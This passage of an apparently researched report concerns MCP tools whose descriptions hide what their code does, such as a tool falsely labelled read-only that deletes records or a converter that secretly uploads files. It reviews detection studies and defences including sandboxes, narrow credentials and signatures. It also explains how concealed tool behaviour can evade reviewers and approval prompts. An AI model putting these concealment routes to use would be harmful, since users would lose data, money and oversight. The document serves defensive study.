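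The detectors differ as much as the definitions. Meng and colleagues adapted He and colleagues' program and ran it on the ClawHub skills, where it found fewer than 1% of the inconsistent ones, compared with the 96.5% reported in the original study. The program was designed to detect undeclared security behaviour, and most of the inconsistencies on ClawHub were of other kinds, so the low figure doesn't show that it fails at its own task. Meng and colleagues couldn't test DCIChecker this way because no public version was available.

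Their experiments also show why omissions are hard to prove. A program can report a contradiction once it finds two conflicting passages, but before it reports that a description omits something, it has to check that nothing else in the package mentions it. When the researchers removed the step that ensures this search is complete, false findings rose from 278 to 5,039.

### Do agents run into the mismatches?

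*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* also tested how mismatches affect an agent's work on 49 tasks, each built so that the easiest solution relied on the faulty part of a real skill. Three fairly small models attempted each task three times with the original skill and three times with a corrected one.

The agents read the faulty skill in 97.1% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the error and failed as a result in 30% of its runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12%. Correcting the skill raised Haiku's average score by 13.6 percentage points but DeepSeek's by only 2.3. DeepSeek often worked around the problem, for example by writing its own code when the skill's code didn't do what its instructions described.

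These results are encouraging only for mismatches that an agent can notice. A tool that doesn't do what its description says tends to disrupt the task, so the agent has a reason to look for another way. It has no such reason if the tool completes the task but also deletes a record. The experiment did not include hidden effects of that kind, so it doesn't show whether stronger models would recover from them.

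### What reading the code cannot reveal

All the detection programs described so far rely mainly on static comparison, which involves reading code without running it and so works only if the code is available. The code for many remote servers is private, so outsiders cannot make the comparison. In July 2026, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) collected the declarations of 98,291 tools from 4,838 remote servers in the official MCP registry. It called none of the tools, so its data do not show how they behaved.

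Published code may also differ from what a remote server runs. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that static analysis can't reveal how an operator has configured a live server or whether the server enforces its access rules. The researchers tested 414 internet-facing servers by interacting with them, and 68 of the vulnerabilities they found received entries in GitHub's advisory database. Such tests can still miss hidden behaviour. For example, a tester who calls a weather tool sees the forecast but can't see the search history that the server keeps.

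Some programs load or select code only after they start. Shen and colleagues describe a server that loads its main code from an outside address at run time. Whoever controls that address can change the tool's behaviour without altering the package a reviewer has read. A program can also build a function's name while it runs and then call that function. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their code analysis misses such calls. DCIChecker has a similar gap with arguments. When the code computes a web address during the call, DCIChecker gives the model a placeholder, so the model can detect that data leaves the machine but not where it goes.

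A developer can also hide an effect in an outside library, because DCIChecker stops tracing a call when it leaves the project's own code. If the developer moved a hidden upload into a separate package with a harmless name, the bundle would contain only the call to that package.

A scanner also has to support the programming language a server is written in. DCIChecker analyses only Python code, which Shi and colleagues estimate accounts for nearly 40% of working MCP servers. Huang and colleagues, who built the scanner for over-privileged tools, tried it on nine servers with deliberate security flaws. Reading the code revealed none of the flaws in the seven JavaScript servers, but running all nine in a sandbox and watching their behaviour exposed every flaw. These servers are an easy test, though, and a sandbox shows only what happens during the run, so it would miss a deletion that the code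 performs only on the first of the month.

A tool that matches its description exactly may still do something it shouldn't be allowed to do. Huang and colleagues, who built MCP-FSD, note that a description can include handling local files without specifying which folders are allowed.

Finally, a comparison applies only to the version that someone checked, so it can't catch a later change like the one in postmark-mcp. The published prevalence figures have the same limitation. Some of the 1,907 mismatched tools may now have accurate descriptions, and later releases may have added new effects to some of the tools that passed DCIChecker's check.

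## Declaring, checking and limiting what a tool does

Comparing a tool's description with its code requires access to the code, and someone has to repeat the comparison after every update. MCP's tool annotations take less work. They let a developer declare what kind of effects a tool has in a form the host can read automatically. If the declaration is false, the user has to rely on limits that the developer doesn't control.

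### The four behaviour hints

The protocol has included annotations since March 2025. Besides a display title, there are four, each of which a developer can set to true or false.

| Hint | Question | Assumed answer if the developer gives none | What a host might do if told the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No | Skip the approval prompt |
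| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes | Leave out a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside parties, such as websites? | Yes | Check the output less closely |

A host that follows the cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as able to delete things, unsafe to repeat and in contact with the outside world. However, a March 2026 Model Context Protocol post acknowledges that many servers have no annotations and that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

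Under the specification, clients trust annotations only from trusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for the official Java software, more bluntly tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

None of the four hints covers authority or money. The echo tool that returned a secret key changes nothing, so its developer could truthfully mark it as read-only. A translation tool that bills for each request might get the same label, unless its developer counted the charge as a change.

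### A false label can remove the approval prompt

The developer who writes a misleading description also sets the hints. Suppose the server whose `query_user_profile` tool deletes records marks that tool as read-only. A host that trusts the hint runs the call without asking the user, and the tool deletes the record. Without the hint, a cautious host would have shown a prompt. The prompt would have repeated the false description, but the user would at least have known that a call was about to happen.

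The other hints can cause similar trouble. If the portfolio calculator that secretly places orders were falsely labelled idempotent, the host would be more likely to retry after a lost reply, which is how the user ended up with duplicate trades. Once an agent has read private data, a company might block it from using tools that contact outside parties. A PDF converter that uploads files would pass this check if its developer had set `openWorldHint` to false.

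The designers of annotations discussed this problem from the start. Model Context Protocol quotes one of the protocol's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, who wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the designers called every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

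The compromise works only if hosts distinguish between trusted and untrusted servers. According to the same post, most clients instead treat any installed server as trusted. A malicious server therefore becomes trusted as soon as a user installs it, and many users install servers without knowing much about them.

As the table shows, every answer that differs from the default makes the host less careful. A host that applies the defaults strictly can therefore ignore all hints from an unknown server without losing any safety, though its users will see more prompts. A host that doesn't apply them can still use a warning that a tool is destructive, because a dishonest developer has little reason to exaggerate the danger.

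### Why hints still help with honest servers

Most misleading descriptions probably come from developers who have nothing to hide, and hints can help them in a way that free text doesn't. A developer can easily write "Query a user's profile" without thinking about the access time that the code also updates. A yes-or-no question about whether the tool changes anything might remind them of it, but it won't help if they have forgotten the update or don't know that a library performs it.

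Hints are also useful when a company runs both the host and the servers. It knows who wrote the labels and can correct them, so it can reasonably let read-only tools run without approval and ask the user before running destructive ones. Model Context Protocol gives the example of an agent asked to clean up old files. Because the deletion tool is marked as destructive, the host lists the files and waits for the user's approval.

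In practice, hosts use the annotations for little else. When the post appeared, no MCP client showed them in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. A group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Anthropic is considering additions, including hints that could change from one call to the next. These would suit a shell tool, which might only list a folder's contents in one call and delete the folder in the next. The server would still supply the hints, so a dishonest developer could still lie.

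### How accurate are the labels?

No published study appears to have measured how often tool annotations are accurate. Anthropic reports that missing annotations cause 30% of rejections from its directory of tools, but this figure doesn't include false annotations. OpenAI does compare annotations with behaviour. In a forum thread, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a notice in which OpenAI wrote that the tool's annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior", though one notice can't show how common such mismatches are.

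Anyone measuring accuracy would first have to settle what the hints mean, because people could honestly disagree about them. In another thread, *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, someone advises a developer to mark a tool that produces a checkout link as read-only, because it creates and changes no data. That may be right if the link already exists. But if the tool opens a new checkout session with a payment company, the label would probably be wrong under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which reserve "read-only" for tools that don't store anything or start a lasting process.

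The word "external" in the open-world hint is just as ambiguous. Depending on where the server runs, it could mean anything beyond the user's computer or only things outside the company's network. A study would best begin with the read-only hint, since a yes-or-no label should be easier to check against code than a sentence of English.

Model Context Protocol suggests asking whether any proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. If the annotation is useful only when true, the system that grants permissions or runs the code should provide the guarantee, for example through a sandbox or narrow credentials.

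### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a tool's code can reach, regardless of the tool's description. Errico and colleagues recommend running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine, with caps on processor time, memory and disk space. They also recommend that the file system be read-only by default, with write access only to named folders, and that the server not inherit any passwords or keys from the user's machine.

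Sandboxing tools would stop many undocumented privileged operations on the user's computer. A sandboxed weather tool couldn't read the user's tax return or end their other programs. Sandboxing would also stop some hidden state changes. A file-search tool with read-only access to a folder couldn't open that folder to every account on the machine. A document tool that keeps copies of what it reads would have to store them inside its container, and deleting the container would normally delete the copies too.

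A sandbox doesn't control what happens on other people's computers. A sandboxed server with a broker's key can still place orders, because the trade takes place at the broker. A sandbox also can't protect a secret that the user has given the server, such as a key it needs for its work.

The main drawback of sandboxing is the setup. Somebody has to decide which folders each server needs, and if they allow too little access, the tool stops working. Errico and colleagues note that a sandbox on the user's own machine responds faster, while one on central infrastructure is easier for a company to monitor and update. Users can't sandbox a server that an outside company operates.

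### Narrow credentials

When a tool has a narrow credential, the service that holds the data or money can refuse operations the credential doesn't cover. The Agentic AI Foundation advises giving a server's token access only to what its tools need, with separate routes for reading and writing. For example, a company could give its reporting agent a read-only database login and keep a different login for the agent that updates records.

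Narrow credentials can help prevent all three harms, but they don't stop a hidden effect that uses the same permission as the stated task, such as postmark-mcp's blind copies of emails.

The current Model Context Protocol specification also lets a server tailor its list of tools to the caller's permissions. An agent with a read-only token might then never see the tools that write, so it wouldn't try calls that would fail. But the server's own code produces this list, so the protection comes from the service refusing calls the token doesn't permit.

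Companies often give every employee the same token because it is easier. Errico and colleagues point out that all actions then appear in the logs under one identity, so nobody can tell whose agent deleted a record. Replacing the token after a leak also means changing every employee's settings. Individual logins solve both problems, but many MCP servers offer only full access or none.

A company can also replace a broad tool with a narrow one. Errico and colleagues note that the official server for Snowflake, a data storage service, has a tool that accepts any SQL command. They suggest tools such as `get_revenue_for_month` instead, which run a query that the company's data team has already approved. An agent working out next year's wage bill then couldn't raise the salaries in the process. But the company has to write and maintain these tools, and an agent can't answer a question that nobody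 anticipated.

### Limits on outbound connections

A sandbox can restrict a server's network traffic to a list of approved addresses. For the PDF converter described as working locally, the list could be empty, which would block the hidden upload. If the code can't convert the file without the upload, the call fails and the user discovers that the description was false.

The list offers little protection if the hidden effect goes through an approved address. postmark-mcp sent its blind copies through Postmark's own service, which the tool had to contact to send any email. Similarly, a broker's server may place orders through the same address it uses to fetch prices. Network limits are therefore most useful against undisclosed transfers to third parties, including requests to a metered service that the user didn't know about.

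A list of allowed addresses is easy to maintain for a tool that looks up exchange rates from one provider. But a web-search tool may need to contact almost any address, and an approved service may change its address. The user also can't control where a remote server sends data after receiving it.

A filter that inspects the content of messages can catch some of what an address list misses. Errico and colleagues, who work for security and compliance companies, recommend scanning tool results for passwords and keys and masking any found. Such a filter could have caught the echo tool's secret before it reached the model, if it recognised the key's format. Their design goal is for these checks to cause no noticeable delay, but they give no measurements. The filter also has to read everything that passes through it, which some users may not want.

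### Caps on spending and on calls

A spending cap limits the loss from unauthorised payments but doesn't prevent them. The bank, broker or metered service has to enforce the cap, because one in the tool's own code is only as reliable as that code.

A cap's effect depends heavily on what it counts. If a price checker secretly buys $500 of shares on each call, a limit of $500 per order would let 30 checks spend $15,000. A limit of $1,000 a day would stop it after the second purchase. A monthly cap of $20 on the document tool that charges 2 cents a page would allow 1,000 pages. An agent that converts 300 pages a day would reach that cap on the fourth day, and any legitimate work would also stop.

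Kraken, the cryptocurrency exchange, lets customers attach limits to an agent's key that restrict the size of its positions and the currency pairs it trades. A tool could still buy and sell the same small amount repeatedly, paying fees each time without holding a large position.

A developer who wants to steal money can stay below a spending cap. A hidden charge of $3 a month would fit within almost any limit that leaves the agent useful. Caps are better protection against a coding error that repeats a payment, because the repeated charges would eventually reach the limit.

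Limiting the number of calls similarly limits state mutations. With a limit of 10 calls a day, the stock checker that reserves a desk lamp each time would leave 10 lamps reserved instead of 30. The manager would get fewer readings, which may be acceptable. The specification requires servers to limit how often clients can call their tools, but a user who doubts the server should set the limit in the host or on the network instead.

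### Confirmation by the bank or broker

When a bank asks a customer to approve a payment in the bank's app, it shows the amount and recipient from the payment request, so the developer of a misleading tool can't replace "Pay $95 to this shop" with "Check balance". This is the main difference from a host's approval prompt, which repeats the tool's description.

Banks in the UK and the EU must already ask for this kind of approval for many online payments, although small or recurring payments can be exempt. The signed mandates described earlier would extend the same idea to agents. Brokers are less likely to ask for approval of each order, because many customers use a key so that a program can trade without them.

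Confirmation protects only against unauthorised financial actions, and only if the customer reads the request. It also slows the agent down, and an order that waits overnight for approval may no longer be worth placing in the morning. A reasonable compromise would be to ask for confirmation only for new recipients, withdrawals and orders above a certain size.

### Leaving the trading tools switched off

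Kraken's server can offer 152 commands as tools, sorted into groups that the user selects when starting it. The default groups cover market data, account information and paper trading, but not live orders or withdrawals. The user has to add the `trade` group to let an agent place live orders, and the `funding` group to let it make withdrawals.

This default prevents several kinds of mistake. An agent that misreads "see whether I should sell" can't place an order if it has no tool for doing so. An error in the order tool's description does no harm while the tool is off. A user who adds the `trade` group knows that the agent can now trade, whereas someone who chose longport-mcp from a catalogue entry might not have realised this.

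Trading should be off by default. LongPort's server allows it unless users add an option to prevent it. Most users may not turn on such options. Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% of users enable the read-only mode in GitHub's server.

Kraken's groups determine which tools the server offers, but they don't limit what the code behind each tool can do, so users still have to trust that code. The server reads the same stored key as Kraken's command-line program. If a customer had stored a key with trading rights for other work, a price tool with hidden code for placing orders could trade even with the `trade` group off. There is no sign that Kraken's server contains code like this, but someone installing a similar server from an unknown developer has to consider the possibility.

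The prompts for orders and withdrawals have the same weakness. In applications that can't display them, the call goes ahead when the model sets an input named `acknowledged` to true. The model then gives the confirmation, which the user may never see, so Kraken advises customers to rely on the application's own prompt.

A restricted key closes most of these gaps because the exchange enforces its limits. Kraken's browser sign-in creates a key that can't make withdrawals. Someone who only wants prices or paper trading needs no key, and if there is none on the machine, a tool can't authorise a hidden order.

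Companies can switch off tools on servers that have no such groups by routing calls through a gateway, a program between hosts and servers, and giving it a list of permitted tools. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made this easier by putting the tool's name in the header of each web request, where a gateway can read it without opening the message.

A list of permitted tools also keeps out tools that a developer adds later. According to Errico and colleagues, almost all hosts make new tools available to the agent automatically, so an update to a code-hosting server could let the agent delete repositories. They recommend that the gateway block any unapproved tool and notify the user. But the gateway has access only to names and arguments, so it would allow `query_user_profile`, even the version that deletes the record.

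### Review before installation

A developer can catch accidental mismatches between a tool's description and its code most easily before anyone else sees the tool. Shi and colleagues recommend updating the description together with the code, claiming only features that already exist, and disclosing outside data transfers, lasting changes and unusual costs. A team could enforce this by requiring someone to reread the description before releasing any tool whose code has changed.

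They also want marketplaces to require evidence that a tool's description matches its code, especially if the tool can do serious harm, and to show users the result. This seems worthwhile because one review can protect everyone who installs the server. Marketplaces would still need people to handle appeals, and they shouldn't present a label such as "checked" as a guarantee, since even the best published detector probably misses about one mismatch in six.

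A review works much better against carelessness than against concealment. A careless developer who learns that a tool saves copies of documents can disclose this in the description, while a dishonest one can hide the code from reviewers in the ways described earlier.

### Pinned versions and signed definitions

Pinning means telling the host to run one exact version of a package instead of the latest one. A user who had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp would never have received the line of code that copied their emails. But pinning preserves whatever is in the chosen version, so a user who pinned the malicious release would have kept running it.

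Pinning also delays security fixes. To deal with this, Errico and colleagues suggest that companies keep a private registry of approved servers and repeat the full review before every update. This could be considerable work for a company with hundreds of servers, and a serious flaw might remain unpatched while reviewers examine the fix. The outside libraries a server uses need pinning too, because they can change while the server's version number stays the same.

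A fingerprint, a short code calculated from a package's contents, identifies the package more reliably than a version number, which is only a name. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint, so the host can refuse to run the altered package. Shen and colleagues recommend this kind of packaging because MCP does not require checks on a server's identity or the integrity of its content. Hosts recognise a server only by its web address or its location on the disk.

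They also recommend that developers use a private key to sign the manifest, here the list of tools and their descriptions. Hosts use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. If users had known to look for Postmark's signature, they could have seen that postmark-mcp came from someone else.

A signature doesn't make the text true, because a developer can sign a false description as easily as an accurate one. It would be more useful for an independent reviewer to compare the description D with the code C and then sign the fingerprints of both together:

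`signature = Sign(reviewer's key, fingerprint(D), fingerprint(C))`

A later change to either the text or the code would then invalidate the signature. For a local server, the host could calculate both fingerprints before each start. For a remote server, it could check the description but not the code, unless the operator could prove which program was running. The signature's value would also depend on the quality of the review.

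### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Both companies run directories of tools for their own applications and now have rules about accurate descriptions. In the 15 April 2026 version of its Software Directory Policy, Anthropic (2026) requires that descriptions "precisely match actual functionality". They must not include unexpected functions or promise features that don't exist. The PDF converter that claims to work locally would break the rule on matching functionality. The MAX order tool, which promises a confirmation that never appears, would break both that rule and the one against promising missing features.

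OpenAI requires a tool's description to explain the tool's purpose and any relevant side effects, and to match what the tool does. It adds in its guidelines: "Side effects should never be hidden or implicit." Developers should also disclose when repeating a call could repeat its effects. OpenAI forbids them from hiding several operations behind one general-purpose tool to avoid listing each one for review.

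Anthropic requires developers to label their tools with all annotations that apply, in particular the read-only and destructive hints. OpenAI requires an explicit true or false for every hint except the idempotent one. OpenAI also explains how to choose. For example, a tool that uploads a file isn't read-only, and a developer can't call a change harmless just because the user could undo it.

Anthropic's rules on money are stricter than its rules on tool descriptions. Unless Anthropic has given written permission, it excludes software that transfers money, cryptocurrency or other financial assets, or carries out financial transactions for users. On a separate page, Anthropic says that connectors in finance, law, medicine and insurance must not enable irreversible or high-consequence actions without the user's explicit confirmation.

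OpenAI lists money transfers, cryptocurrency transfers and investment trades among its prohibited services. It allows tools to sell physical goods, but in most cases the customer has to complete the purchase on the seller's own website. A product search tool could still have a misleading description, but it would be harder for it to buy something unnoticed if the customer has to pay on a checkout page.

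These exclusions keep the most dangerous tools out of the directories without anyone having to judge their descriptions. But they also exclude accurately described tools, so a broker couldn't list an order tool with OpenAI even if its description were perfect and its confirmation reliable. Users who want an agent to trade must install a server from elsewhere, where there may be no review.

It is less clear how well the companies enforce their rules on descriptions. Anthropic reviews software when a developer submits it and again afterwards, and it requires a test account with sample data. Calling a tool through such an account shows whether it does its stated job, but not necessarily what else it does on the developer's own computers. Anthropic's directory terms also require developers to guarantee that their software follows the policy, which gives the company grounds for complaint but doesn't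 verify that the software complies. OpenAI uses automated review to look for incorrect annotations and lets developers appeal. Neither company appears to have published figures on how many mismatches between description and behaviour its review misses.

OpenAI also verifies the identity of everyone who submits a tool and can remove developers who hide what their tools do. This makes concealment riskier for developers and gives users who lose money someone to pursue.

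### The measures compared

A measure that corrects a careless developer's mistake may do nothing against a dishonest developer, so the last two columns treat them separately.

| Measure | Privileged operations | State mutations | Financial actions | Against honest error | Against concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour hints | Little help | Can prompt a warning | Can prompt a warning | Useful if the developer knows about the effect | None, and a false hint can remove the prompt |
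| Sandbox | Stops many on the user's machine | Protects files outside the permitted folders | No help with remote accounts | Strong | Strong within the same limits |
| Narrow credentials | Stop those that need an extra permission | Stop writes by tools that only need to read | Stop trades and payments the key doesn't allow | Strong | Strong, unless the task needs the same permission |
| Outbound network limits | Stop transfers to unapproved addresses | Stop changes at unapproved services | Stop payments through unapproved services | Strong | Partial, because approved services can carry hidden effects |
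| Spending cap | None | None | Limits the loss | Strong against repeated payments | Partial, because small thefts fit under the cap |
| Confirmation by the bank or broker | None | None | Stops payments the customer rejects | Strong | Strong if the customer reads the request |
| Switching tools off | Removes those tools' operations | Removes those tools' changes | Removes openly offered trading and payments | Strong | Weak if the effect is in a tool that stays on |
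| Review against the code | Can find them | Can find them | Can find them | Strong, because the developer can correct the text | Partial, because the developer can hide the code |
| Pinned version | Blocks later additions | Blocks later additions | Blocks later additions | Stops new errors but keeps old ones | Stops a later switch but not code already there |
| Developer's signature on the definitions | Exposes altered text | Exposes altered text | Exposes altered text | None | Exposes impostors but not a developer's own false description |
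| Directory rules | Require disclosure | Require disclosure | Exclude most tools that move money | Useful when a reviewer notices the error | Depends on detection, though verified identities discourage it |
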